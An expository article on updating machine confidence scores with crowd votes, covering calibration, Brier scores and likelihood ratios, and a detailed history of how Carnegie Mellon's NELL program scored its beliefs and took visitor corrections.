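# Correcting a machine's confidence with crowd votes, and the limits of thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback

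## Confidence scores and what one vote should change

Many computer systems that store or produce claims about the world attach a confidence score to each claim. The score, usually between 0 and 1, is the system's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. A knowledge base, which is a stored collection of claims such as "Pittsburgh is a city", may hold a score for every entry. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can give a percentage with its answer. Some of these systems also let the public mark a claim or an answer right or wrong. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon program that began collecting claims from the web in 2010, took such marks from visitors, and chat assistants now put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies. Each mark is a vote, one person's binary judgement on one claim or answer.

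Correcting a confidence score with votes is first a problem in probability. The score has a definite meaning, each vote is evidence, and Bayes' rule combines the two. Many errors come from choosing the rule's inputs carelessly.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If scores are well calibrated, about eight of every ten claims scored 0.8 are true. *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) defines it the same way for human judges: 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated person rates at 0.8 are true. In an example from *Confident AI* (2022), a score of 0.9 is overconfident if answers with that score are right less than 90% of the time, and underconfident if they are right more often.

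Calibration is a property of a group of claims, not of any single claim. When ten claims are each scored 0.8 and eight turn out to be true, the scores on the two false claims are not mistakes. Ten claims are also too few for a good test. Even with perfect calibration, exactly eight of the ten would be true only about 30% of the time, so finding seven true is little evidence of poor calibration.

To grade scores against outcomes, researchers often use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Over n claims one takes the mean:

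Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower squared error is better. A confidence score of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 on a true claim and 0.64 on a false one, so ten claims scored at 0.8 average 0.16 if eight are true. If only five are true, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every claim 0.5.

Squaring the error rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a claim is true with probability q and someone states p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so stating q minimizes the expected penalty. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term also means that the Brier score measures more than calibration. A system that assigns 0.8 to every claim and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated,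 but its average penalty is 0.16. A system that could separate the true claims from the false would have a lower penalty.

### How a score can be high and wrong

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 language models and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 0.367. The paper also stresses that its most accurate model is not its best calibrated, though the two models in question have the same Brier score to three decimals. The human volunteer makes the point better: 70.5% accuracy against 82.7% for the most accurate model, with a nearly identical Brier score (0.105 against 0.103).

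A more recent model did badly on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They then had it try to settle them. An audit removed 13 problems, and the model solved 9 of the remaining 87. The mean stated probability was 0.617, while the success rate was 0.103.

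| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The Brier score was 0.351, again worse than giving every problem a probability of 0.5. The scores failed as probabilities but ranked the problems tolerably, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model often gave high scores to problems where it had a plausible first reduction but no proof. This was one model on a list it made itself, and a list that admits only high scores will tend to collect scores that are too high, so the size of the gap may not carry over to problems that somebody else picks.

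A confidence score can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own and when it is presented as the user's. The models gave broadly similar confidence to right and wrong answers, but consistently gave more to answers presented as their own. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the assistant.

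The same confidence score also means different things in different systems. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported average confidence of 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100, but their accuracy was 97.1% and 84.3%. The quiz is small (34 questions in three variants, by a single author at a company), but the gap in accuracy is wide enough to show the problem. Someone who sees only the confidence scores can't tell which of the two models to discount. That takes information about the truth from outside the system, and votes are an easy way to get it.

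### A vote as evidence

Suppose a stored claim stands at 0.60. Its odds, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A visitor now presses thumbs-down. How far the score should fall depends on voter reliability, the probability that this person's vote matches the truth. Let it be 80%. If the claim is true, the chance of a thumbs-down is 20%; if the claim is false, the chance is 80%. The likelihood ratio compares the two: 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

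new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the claim's probability is now 0.375/1.375, or about 0.27. A thumbs-up from the same person would have multiplied the odds by 4 and raised its probability to about 0.86.

A thumbs-down from a voter who is right 80% of the time lowers a claim's confidence from 0.60 to 0.27, not 0.20, because the original score was based on some evidence, which still counts after the vote. For the same reason, an inflated score is hard to bring down. A claim at 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and one such vote lowers it only to 0.96. It takes four to bring it below one half.

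The Brier score can measure how much a vote helps. If 0.60 was a calibrated probability, the expected penalty before the vote is 0.24. A single vote from a fairly reliable person reduces it by a third, to about 0.16, averaged over the two ways the vote could go.

This result depends on the 80% reliability, though, and real people may fall well short of it. Stinson and colleagues had 376 participants judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and report that the average participant was right about 62% of the time. A thumbs-down from someone that reliable multiplies the odds by 0.61, which lowers the claim's score only from 0.60 to 0.48. At 50% reliability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score should not change. Below 50%, a thumbs-down should raise the score and a thumbs-up should lower it. Designers can measure reliability on claims whose truth they already know or estimate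 it from the votes themselves.

A binary vote also leaves out how sure the voter was. The participants had clicked on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these full ratings with a version that recorded only whether each rating was above or below 0.5. With ten ratings per claim, a majority vote on the binary version reached nearly 70% accuracy, and a plain average of the full ratings reached about 73%.

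### Three votes, or one vote three times

If three people who are each 80% reliable press thumbs-down, the odds become 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.023, and the score falls to about 0.02. Multiplying this way is valid only if the votes are independent given the truth. This means that among true claims, and separately among false ones, knowing how one person voted doesn't help predict how another voted.

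Suppose instead that the second and third voters saw the first thumbs-down and copied it. They would have copied it whether the claim was true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the claim is true should stay at 0.27. The tally is three thumbs-down in both cases, so we can't tell from the tally alone whether the claim is almost certainly false or still has a better than one-in-four chance of being true.

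Copying is the extreme case, but votes also fail to be independent when people draw on overlapping facts. When Stinson and colleagues combined their participants' ratings by adding log odds (the same update, since adding logarithms multiplies odds), the results were highly overconfident and crowded towards 0 and 1. A misconception that many people share is counted in the sum once for each person who holds it. Averaging the log odds, which amounts to treating the whole crowd as one noisy rater, gave underconfident results.

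The sum and the average always fall on the same side of 0.5, so a designer who checked only how often the crowd's verdict was right would not notice that the sum inflates confidence. The right confidence lies between the two, because the votes carry as much evidence as some smaller number of independent votes. If three thumbs-down votes carry the evidence of two independent ones, confidence in the claim should be about 0.09. Theory alone does not determine that smaller number. The researchers corrected their totals using claims with known answers, and a hundred or fewer were enough.

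### Voters who approve everything

If the claim starts at 0.60 again and three people who give everything a thumbs-up vote on it, the score should stay at 0.60. The chance of a thumbs-up from each of them is 100% whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The score should also stay the same with three thousand such voters.

A system that assumes every voter is 80% reliable gives a very different result. Each thumbs-up multiplies the odds by 4, so three raise them from 1.5 to 96, which is a score of about 0.99. The voters were honest and didn't copy each other, so their votes pass the independence test, and a designer who guards only against copying will miss the problem. If the original 0.60 was well calibrated, the change raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.39. This is the simplest way that unselective input creates confidence no evidence supports. Input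 is unselective when a system accepts text or votes without checking whether their source distinguishes true claims from false ones.

For *Bayesian Knowledge Corroboration with Logical Rules and User Feedback* (2010), Kasneci, Van Gael and colleagues paid online workers to mark 1,104 statements, most of them taken from a knowledge base, as true or false. One worker marked 768 statements and called 693 of them true, about 90%, though only about 72% of the collection was true. The researchers' model estimated that he was right about 89% of true statements and 8% of false ones, which means he called 92% of false statements true. His "true" vote therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.89/0.92, or 0.97, and should lower confidence in a claim from 0.60 to 0.59.

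Where most claims are true, a voter can have respectable overall accuracy without being able to tell true claims from false ones. If this man's batch had the same mix as the whole collection, he was right about two-thirds of the time simply because most statements were true. If we used two-thirds as his reliability, his thumbs-up would double the odds and raise the claim from 0.60 to 0.75. The likelihood ratio requires both how often a person approves true claims and how often they approve false ones.

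### What the vote changes

So far, the vote has changed only the score of one stored claim. This is the easiest case to reason about because the score belongs to the claim the voter judged.

A vote may also change the program's confidence in the general rule that produced the claim. Suppose a program collects city names with the rule that whatever follows the words "cities such as" is a city, and suppose people have checked 100 of the rule's claims and found 60 true. The claim started at 0.60 because of that record. A thumbs-down lowers the claim to 0.27, but it should barely change the program's confidence in the rule. Even if the claim were certainly false, the record would only become 60 out of 101, or 0.594, since one more error is unsurprising from a rule that is wrong 40% of the time. Many votes together can change the record much more, so bad votes can do real damage. If the people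 who approve everything vote on another hundred of the rule's claims, and the program counts each thumbs-up as a confirmed truth, the record becomes 160 out of 200. Every new claim from the rule then starts at 0.80 instead of 0.60, before anyone has checked it.

A vote may instead change the behaviour of a whole model. A language model's answers come from a very large set of numerical parameters that training adjusts, not from a list of claims with a score beside each. When developers train on a thumbs-down, they alter parameters that also shape the answers to questions the voter never saw. There may be no stored probability and no likelihood ratio to multiply it by. The training makes replies like the approved ones more common, but the vote alone does not show whether the voter was judging the reply's truth or its tone.

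## How NELL scored its beliefs and took corrections from visitors

NELL, short for Never-Ending Language Learner, ran around the clock from January 2010 until late 2018 or early 2019. Its team called each stored claim a belief. NELL retrained itself on its own beliefs, so a false belief with a high score could produce more false beliefs. For the same reason, a visitor's vote to correct one belief could in principle also affect claims that no visitor had seen.

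### From seed examples to beliefs

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of NELL. Its developers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and musicians, and 55 relations, such as the one that links a team to the sport it plays. They call both categories and relations "predicates". They supplied 10 to 15 true examples, or seeds, for each predicate. They also gave each category five text patterns to start from and each relation five false examples, which they typically made by mixing up the terms of the true ones. Finally, they specified which categories exclude each other (an athlete is never a city) and which kinds of thing each relation can link.

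Four programs, or readers, then searched for more examples, each using a different kind of evidence:

- The pattern reader (CPL) worked through two billion sentences from 500 million web pages. It learned which phrases tend to surround known members of a category, such as "op-ed page of X" for newspapers, and then collected whatever else filled the X.
- The list reader (CSEAL) sent a few known examples to a search engine, fetched the pages that came back and looked for lists and tables that contained them. Other entries in the same list became candidates.
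- The spelling reader (CMC) classified phrases by their form. The last word "peak", for instance, counted in favour of a mountain. It examined only candidates from the other readers, and it left a category alone until NELL had at least 100 beliefs about it.
- The rule reader (RL) looked only at the stored beliefs. One of its rules, with a probability of 0.90, was that an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league.

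The readers gave each candidate a probability. Another component, the Knowledge Integrator, compared their proposals and promoted the best-supported candidates to beliefs. The readers then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs. NELL completed 66 of these cycles in its first 67 days.

The design resembles expectation maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating unknown labels from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. No step in the cycle checks whether the labels are true. The seeds were the only category examples a person had confirmed, and NELL's own beliefs soon outnumbered them.

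### A score that counted patterns

For the pattern reader, the probability of a candidate depended on a count:

score = 1 − 0.5^c

Here c is the number of learned patterns that picked out the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give about 0.94. The list reader used the same formula, with c as the number of page templates that produced the candidate.

Carlson and colleagues describe these probabilities as heuristic. The formula gives the probability that at least one of c patterns is right if each is wrong half the time and their errors are independent. Errors are not independent when two patterns misread the same kind of sentence, just as votes are not independent when voters copy each other, but the formula still counts both patterns. It also gives every pattern equal weight, whatever its record, and counts only evidence in favour, so a pattern that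 fails to match a phrase does not lower that phrase's score.

The Knowledge Integrator promoted a candidate when a single reader scored it above 0.9. The pattern reader needed four patterns to give a score that high. The Knowledge Integrator also promoted lower-scoring candidates if more than one reader had proposed them. A phrase supported by one text pattern and one web list could therefore become a belief even though each reader scored it only 0.5, while two patterns within one reader would have scored 0.75 and not been enough. By the paper's counts, about 57% of the first 242,453 beliefs were promoted because more than one reader had proposed them.

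The integrator did not promote a candidate that already belonged to an excluded category, or a relation that linked the wrong kinds of thing. But in this version, once the integrator had promoted a candidate to a belief, it never demoted that belief.

### How one error led to others

Several judges checked 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run. They found that 90% were correct in the first 22 iterations, 71% in the next 22, and 57% in the last 22. A sample of 100 can easily be off by ten points, but that doesn't explain a drop of 33. Overall, about 74% of the beliefs were correct, so NELL had roughly 64,000 false beliefs after 67 days and no way to drop any of them.

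Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The easiest claims come first, so later iterations need better readers to stay equally accurate. And false beliefs train the readers to make further errors. The decline was very uneven, as the judges found when they checked 25 beliefs per period for a selection of predicates:

| Predicate | Correct, iterations 1–22 | Correct, 23–44 | Correct, 45–66 | Beliefs added, 1–22 | Added, 23–44 | Added, 45–66 |
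|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,384 | 890 | 748 |
| City | 92% | 80% | 96% | 4,311 | 3,362 | 1,002 |
| Team won trophy | 88% | 72% | 44% | 119 | 104 | 174 |
| Card game | 40% | 20% | 0% | 584 | 552 | 2,472 |

Card games did worst, apparently because the web is full of spam about online casinos. The readers extracted strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as names of games. In the last third of the run, NELL added more than four times as many card games as in the second third, and the judges found no true ones in their sample. Yet at least one reader must have assigned each of them a score of 0.5 or more, because the counting formula can't produce less and the spelling reader's minimum was 0.75. If those scores had been calibrated, about half of the 25 or more would have been true.

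NELL classified internet cookies as baked goods in a few steps. "Cookies" was already in the baked-goods category. The pattern reader found the word in other text, evidently about web browsers, and learned the pattern "X are enabled in" for that category. The pattern matched "persistent cookies", which are small files that a browser keeps. The spelling reader gave phrases ending in "cookies" a high probability of being baked goods. Because both readers put "persistent cookies" in the same category, the integrator promoted it to a belief.

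Their agreement was weak evidence, since both readers had misinterpreted the word "cookies". NELL then added the new belief to its training examples, where it could reinforce the pattern that had produced it. According to press accounts from October 2010, NELL later classified computer files as baked goods too, because it had found sentences about people deleting their files as well as their cookies.

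A web page could also directly cause errors in one of NELL's reading components. Waterhaus (2011), in *Regarding the twitter interface*, asked NELL's mailing list whether the program learned from Twitter, because its beliefs contained so many misspellings. Bryan Kisiel, one of NELL's developers, replied that it had no special connection to Twitter, which supported only a handful of its beliefs. He traced a run of misspellings of "pregnancy" to a page filled with common misspellings to raise its search ranking. The list reader treated them as different things of the same kind, and they went into a category for conditions that are not diseases. Kisiel added that the spelling reader often picked up strange spellings.

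A later error seems to have come from self-training. NELL had learned many sports positions, such as "quarterback" and "first base", but it also had high confidence that phrases ending in "layer", such as "defence layer" and "cloud layer", were sports positions. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives this as an example of an error that spreads as a program trains on its own labels. The paper notes that some phrases with that ending do name positions, but most do not, and NELL had no easy way to detect this. It doesn't explain where the error began, though it may be relevant that "player" ends in the same five letters.

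Some of NELL's odd beliefs arose because it kept searching for members of a category after it had found nearly all of them. There are few planets, so it went on to propose "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". It proposed "gladness" and "loneliness" as emotions early on, and "incredible lightness" and "cavilingness" much later.

### Later versions could delete a belief

By 2018 NELL had 293 categories and 461 relations, and the team had added readers that searched the live web and classified images. Promotion was no longer permanent. In each iteration the readers could propose deletions as well as additions, and the Knowledge Integrator set each belief's final confidence score and could now drop beliefs that had lost support. The exclusion rules were also softer, so a belief that broke one incurred a penalty instead of an automatic refusal.

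A correction still spread slowly. When one belief changed, the integrator reconsidered only the beliefs that a rule linked to it directly. It could reach more distant beliefs only in later iterations.

The old promotion rule became the definition of high confidence. A belief qualified if one reader gave it a score of at least 0.9 or if several readers proposed it independently. In July 2017, after 1,064 iterations, NELL stored about 117 million beliefs, of which 3.81 million met that standard. The other 97% were weaker candidates, so a strange entry in NELL's files is not necessarily a high-confidence belief.

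The ability to delete a belief helps only if something reveals that the belief is false. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program learning on its own can detect whether its beliefs are consistent but can't observe whether they are correct. Under strong assumptions, though, consistency does reveal accuracy. Suppose three readers decide whether phrases name cities, with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, and suppose their errors are independent. Readers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at the rate

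a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The other two pairs give two more equations of the same form, and if every reader does better than chance, the three equations determine the three accuracies without anyone having to check the phrases. For example, if readers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of phrases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the accuracies must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

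This simple form of the method fails when readers share errors, as with the cookies, because a shared mistake looks like agreement and makes both readers seem more accurate. The team therefore treated independence as probable instead of certain. On 15 categories, the resulting estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than 0.01 on average, but in 2018 the method was not yet part of the running program. It also estimates how often a reader is right overall, which would not by itself single out the false belief about cookies, whereas people could identify it.

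### Who marked the beliefs

During the 2010 run, people judged only the rules that NELL proposed, not its beliefs. Each batch of rules took a few minutes to review, and people approved 92% of the rules. One rejected rule, which NELL gave a probability of 0.62, would have located any blog in the media business in New York. The researchers planned to let a person help for 10 to 15 minutes a day.

Next, one staff member reviewed NELL's beliefs every ten iterations and gave feedback, until the job grew too large. In January 2011, Kisiel described what followed in a mailing-list discussion that Danforth (2011) had started under the title *Thoughts on Watson?*. The staff had hurried to build a new feedback system with its own interface. They were also collecting people's replies to NELL's Twitter posts but had not yet fed them into the program. Since they could no longer check everything themselves,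 they wanted NELL to select which questions to ask.

When the team was designing its public voting system, Kisiel already thought that simple right-or-wrong marks would be useful for categories but much less useful for relations.

Mitchell and colleagues report that people supplied 85,088 negative marks over NELL's first 802 iterations, an average of 1,467 a month, or 2.4 per predicate per month. A large burst came between iterations 100 and 177. During the first two years, most of the feedback came from members of the research project, so the "crowd" was largely the people who had built the program. In later years most came from outsiders, either visitors to the website or followers of NELL's Twitter account.

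The marks were also few compared with the number of beliefs. Even if each of the 85,088 marks had concerned a different high-confidence belief, they would have covered only about one in 45 of the 3.81 million that NELL had in July 2017.

Nearly all the feedback was negative, so a belief with no mark is hard to interpret. Many visitors may have checked it and found no error, or nobody may have looked at it, and the published totals do not separate the two cases. The negative marks were still useful for training because they gave NELL more false examples. Its reading components could take true examples from the stored beliefs, but false ones came mostly from categories that exclude each other, and were scarce where the list of categories had no close rivals.

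NELL lacked false examples for some categories, including machine-learning authors. Fewer than half of its 1,000 most confident entries in that category were correct, compared with well over 95% for rivers and body parts. Many of the wrong entries were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding neighbouring categories, such as authors on human-computer interaction, to supply the missing false examples. A visitor who marked Kraut's entry as wrong would also have supplied one.

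### What a mark did to the score

Neither of the team's two papers gives a rule for how far a negative mark lowered a belief's score. The closest description of how NELL stored human feedback is in *NELL2RDF* (Giménez-García, Duarte and colleagues, 2018), which converted NELL's data to a standard format and catalogued the evidence behind each belief. It lists a component named SpreadsheetEdits, which used human feedback to modify the knowledge base. The records for each edit include the user, the action, the belief and the file from which the component read the change, but the paper does not explain how the edit affected the score.

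Kisiel (2013), in *Data set with source page info*, also treats human feedback as a source of evidence. He lists it alongside the seeds as one of the less common sources, and says that most of the evidence came from the pattern and list readers.

NELL therefore stored a mark as a piece of evidence, with a record of who had made it. The documents don't show how much weight a mark carried, or whether two people's marks counted for more than one person's. A negative mark may have removed the belief outright, or the integrator may have balanced it against the readers' proposals. None of the documents mentions an estimate of voter reliability, though the user's name beside each edit would have made one possible. So we can't say what likelihood ratio, if any, NELL in effect gave to a visitor's vote.

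The effect of feedback through training is clearer, at least in outline. Mitchell and colleagues list labelled examples from the website among the readers' training data, along with the seeds and NELL's own beliefs. A negative mark on "persistent cookies" could then serve as a false example of a baked good. After the next round of training, the spelling reader should put less weight on the ending "cookies", and the pattern "X are enabled in" should count for less. Both changes would lower the scores of phrases that nobody had marked.

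The size of those changes would depend on the rest of the training data and on how the developers had built each reader. True examples such as "oatmeal cookies" would rightly pull the spelling reader the other way, while any false belief still in the category would pull it the wrong way. By 2016 the developers had introduced a new version of the spelling reader and were working on a new pattern reader, partly to make both more sensitive to human feedback. The earlier versions had presumably responded too weakly to it.

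### Whether the marks made NELL more accurate

The 2018 article reports a test of NELL's accuracy over time. The researchers chose 12 points in NELL's history, the last in November 2016. For each point, they trained the readers on the knowledge base as it stood then. The readers then ranked new candidates for 31 predicates (18 categories and 13 relations). From the top 1,000 candidates for each predicate, the researchers selected the first ten, 20 from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000.

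That makes 50 candidates per predicate at each point. Different versions often proposed the same candidates, so the 12 samples contained about 350 different ones per predicate, or roughly 11,000 in all. The researchers labelled every one by hand. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when correct candidates come near the top of the list. It rose over the years, on a chart with a scale from 0.25 to 0.6, which shows that NELL's reading improved, though even the later versions put many errors among their top 1,000.

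The researchers excluded every candidate on which NELL had ever received human feedback, so the rise can't come from people removing errors that the test would have counted. If the feedback helped, it did so by improving the readers or NELL's other beliefs.

But excluding the marked beliefs also kept the test from measuring the most direct benefit of a vote, the correction of the marked belief. Nearly all the marks were negative, so the exclusion mostly removed known errors. An early version would probably have made some of those errors that a later, corrected version would not, so leaving them out may have made the early versions look better than they were.

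It is hard to credit the votes with the improvement, mainly because the test included no version of NELL that ran without them. Over the same years the program gained new reading components and millions of beliefs, either of which could explain the improvement. The test material also changed. Versions up to November 2014 all worked on web data from that month, while the 2015 and 2016 versions used web data from those later dates. The timing of the feedback doesn't help either, because feedback became rarer as accuracy rose, which could mean that NELL needed less correction or that people had lost interest.

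In Danforth's discussion of January 2011, a list member named Chris Troutner had proposed a much better experiment, which was to start a second project from a snapshot of the knowledge base, let the public correct that copy, and compare the two after a few months. If both copies had kept the same readers and the same web data, the difference between them would have measured the effect of the votes. Kisiel replied that the team would get to crowdsourcing eventually. The 2018 article reports no such comparison.

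### Bad text and careless votes

Every error whose history is known came from web text or from NELL's training on its own beliefs. The cookies and the casino phrases date from the 2010 run, when people approved rules but did not vote on beliefs, so careless visitors can't have caused them. None of the papers or mailing-list discussions describes a false belief that got into NELL because visitors voted for it.

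The intake of text, by contrast, was unselective. The list reader downloaded whatever promising pages a search engine returned, including pages built to deceive search engines. When John Ohno, another list member, suggested starting with cleaner sources such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, Kisiel agreed that this would be valuable, but the list reader could not work from a stored collection and the team lacked the time to change it. He added that the team saw so many ways to get more out of the text that they were not inclined to worry much about NELL's current mistakes.

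Visitors rarely marked anything as right, so they had little opportunity to vote false beliefs in, but they may still have done harm by carelessly marking true beliefs as wrong. A missing true belief would be much harder to notice than a visible error, such as the belief that internet cookies are baked goods. The 2018 article does not report how many of the 85,088 negative marks were mistaken. Careless voting may have removed many true beliefs from NELL, but there is no evidence that it did.

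NELL stopped without a clear final date. The newest facts on its home page were from September 2018, and the newest on its Twitter account were from February 2019. In the project's discussion group, *NELL*, one user asked on 20 February 2019 about an outage, and another wrote on 6 March that the server had been unavailable for some time.

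## What a right-or-wrong mark could not tell NELL

On 24 January 2011, in the mailing-list discussion that Danforth had started, Kisiel explained why he expected a voting interface to be hard to design. He wrote that right-or-wrong marks were less useful for relations than for categories because most of the benefit with a relation came from learning why the claim was wrong. His three examples show that a voter can answer correctly and still teach NELL little, or even damage a true belief.

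### Screwdrivers, rabbits and garbage trucks

Kisiel began with an example, the claim that a screwdriver is a type of pest. The claim is wrong because the relation links an animal to a broader kind of animal, and a screwdriver is not an animal. He wrote that NELL got much more from that reason than from being told only that the claim was wrong.

NELL rejected relations between the wrong kinds of thing, so once it drops the belief that a screwdriver is an animal, it can reject every other claim that requires a screwdriver to be one, such as a claim about what screwdrivers eat. The readers can also train on the correction as an example of something that isn't an animal. Marking the pest claim "wrong" removes only that claim, and NELL could still propose that a screwdriver is a type of rodent.

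Mitchell (2014), who led the project, writes this constraint as an implication: if x plays the sport y, then x is an athlete and y is a sport. So if a visitor marks a relation claim right, both category claims follow, but if the visitor marks it wrong, nothing definite follows about either one, because an athlete may not play that particular sport.

NELL had recently concluded that rabbits were a kind of pest, and the team regarded this as correct for its purposes. But NELL had reached that conclusion using "pests" to mean insects, and rabbits are not insects. A visitor who pressed "right" would have been correct about gardens but would have confirmed a mistake about insects, while one who pressed "wrong" would have rejected a true statement. Kisiel's team had to invent a new kind of feedback for claims that are wrong only in certain contexts.

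His last example was imaginary. Suppose NELL claims that Apple owns the garbage trucks in New York City. Anybody would call that incorrect, taking Apple to be the computer company. But NELL might have started from the claim that Manhattan owns the trucks, learned that Manhattan is also called the Big Apple, and wrongly shortened that name to "Apple". NELL could not tell from a visitor's mark that the visitor was rejecting a claim about the company, not the claim that Manhattan owns the trucks.

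Voter reliability does not help here, because the voter is judging a different claim from the one NELL stored. Visitors who take Apple to be the company will press "wrong" whether or not Manhattan owns its trucks, so their votes have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the stored claim. Suppose half the visitors make this mistake, and the other half judge the stored claim and are right 80% of the time. Then 60% of all visitors press "wrong" if the stored claim is true, and 90% do if it is false. A thumbs-down therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, and lowers a score of 0.60 only to 0.50. A system that assumed everyone was judging the stored claim with 80% reliability would lower the score to 0.27.

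A thumbs-up is still strong evidence in this case, since only people who share NELL's reading would give one. With the rabbits, however, the everyday reading is true, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence and a thumbs-down is strong evidence.

The team worked on the underlying confusion with ConceptResolver (Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2011), a NELL component that separates a word's senses by the types of thing it can name and finds different names for the same thing. This may resolve that confusion in the stored claims, but a visitor still sees only words. Kisiel expected that more attention to synonyms would make it harder to show a person clearly what a given belief was.

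### Dividing the blame

How much does a "wrong" say about the reasons behind a claim? Suppose the screwdriver claim rests on three premises:

- a screwdriver is an animal;
- pests are animals;
- NELL correctly read the text that calls the one a kind of the other.

Suppose also that the claim is true if all three premises hold and false otherwise, and that the premises are independent. The three premises can be true or false in eight combinations. A reliable "right" leaves only the combination in which all three hold, while a reliable "wrong" leaves the other seven. Nearly all of NELL's feedback was negative, so for relations its visitors mostly gave the less informative mark.

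Let the premises have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The claim is wrong with probability 1 − p₁p₂p₃, and whenever a premise is false the claim is wrong too. Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(premise i is false, given "wrong") = (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₁p₂p₃)

If each of the three premises starts at 0.80, the claim has a probability of 0.512. After a "wrong" from someone who is never mistaken, each premise is false with probability 0.20/0.488, or 0.41, so its probability of being true falls from 0.80 to 0.59. The three probabilities of being false add up to more than 1 because more than one premise may be false. If the voter is right only 80% of the time, each premise falls to 0.68. The drop is also smaller when the chain of reasons is longer. With ten premises at 0.80, even a perfect voter's "wrong" lowers each one only to 0.78.

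When the perfect voter marks a conclusion drawn from three premises as wrong, NELL's confidence in each premise falls from a calibrated 0.80 to 0.59, and the expected Brier penalty on each rises from 0.16 to 0.24. The mark establishes for certain that the conclusion is false, but it doesn't help NELL choose which premise to drop.

Unequal confidence concentrates the blame on whatever NELL already doubted:

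| Premise | Equal confidence | NELL doubts the false premise | NELL doubts a true premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screwdriver is an animal | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| Pests are animals | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.13 |
| NELL read the text correctly | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.83 |

In the middle case, the mark has the effect its sender would want. In the last column, the vote and the arithmetic are both correct, but the true premise about pests loses most of its support while the false one about screwdrivers hardly changes. The scores determine how much support each premise loses, so the correction falls on the right premise only if the scores were sensible to begin with. NELL's often were not. Its pattern reader gave a candidate a score of 0.94 for matching any four patterns, however unreliable those patterns had been.

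Asking the visitor one more question fixes this. In the equal case, the question is whether a screwdriver is an animal. The visitor answers no, so that premise drops to zero. The other two return to exactly 0.80, because the false premise is enough to explain why the claim was wrong, and the "wrong" mark no longer counts against them. If the visitor had answered yes, the error would have to lie in the other two premises, and each would have fallen to 0.44. The question also works in the last column of the table, where the scores alone had misidentified the false premise.

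Troutner, the list member who had wanted to let the public correct a copy of the knowledge base, suggested that NELL could work out which belief was to blame without asking. If NELL is confident that Apple owns the garbage trucks, and people have firmly told it that this is false, it should find the change to its other beliefs that best removes the contradiction. Here that would mean lowering its confidence that Apple, the Big Apple and New York are the same thing. Kisiel liked the idea but replied that the Knowledge Integrator was still the "clunky heuristic thing" of a year before and needed an upgrade first. He said that minimizing error in this way was already popular in the team, and he thought the need to use vague feedback might push them towards it. Troutner's method amounts to the calculation above done over many beliefs at once, so it has the same weakness. It would identify the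 mistaken name only if NELL had been less confident in the name than in its other premises.

### A correction as evidence

The Apple example is a case of entity resolution, the general task of deciding which records refer to the same person or thing. A database of scientific papers has to do this for every author with a common name. In *Human-Machine Cooperation with Epistemological DBs*, Wick, Schultz and McCallum (2012) built a prototype of such a database, with over ten million records of authors, papers, venues and institutions, and asked what should happen when a user corrects it.

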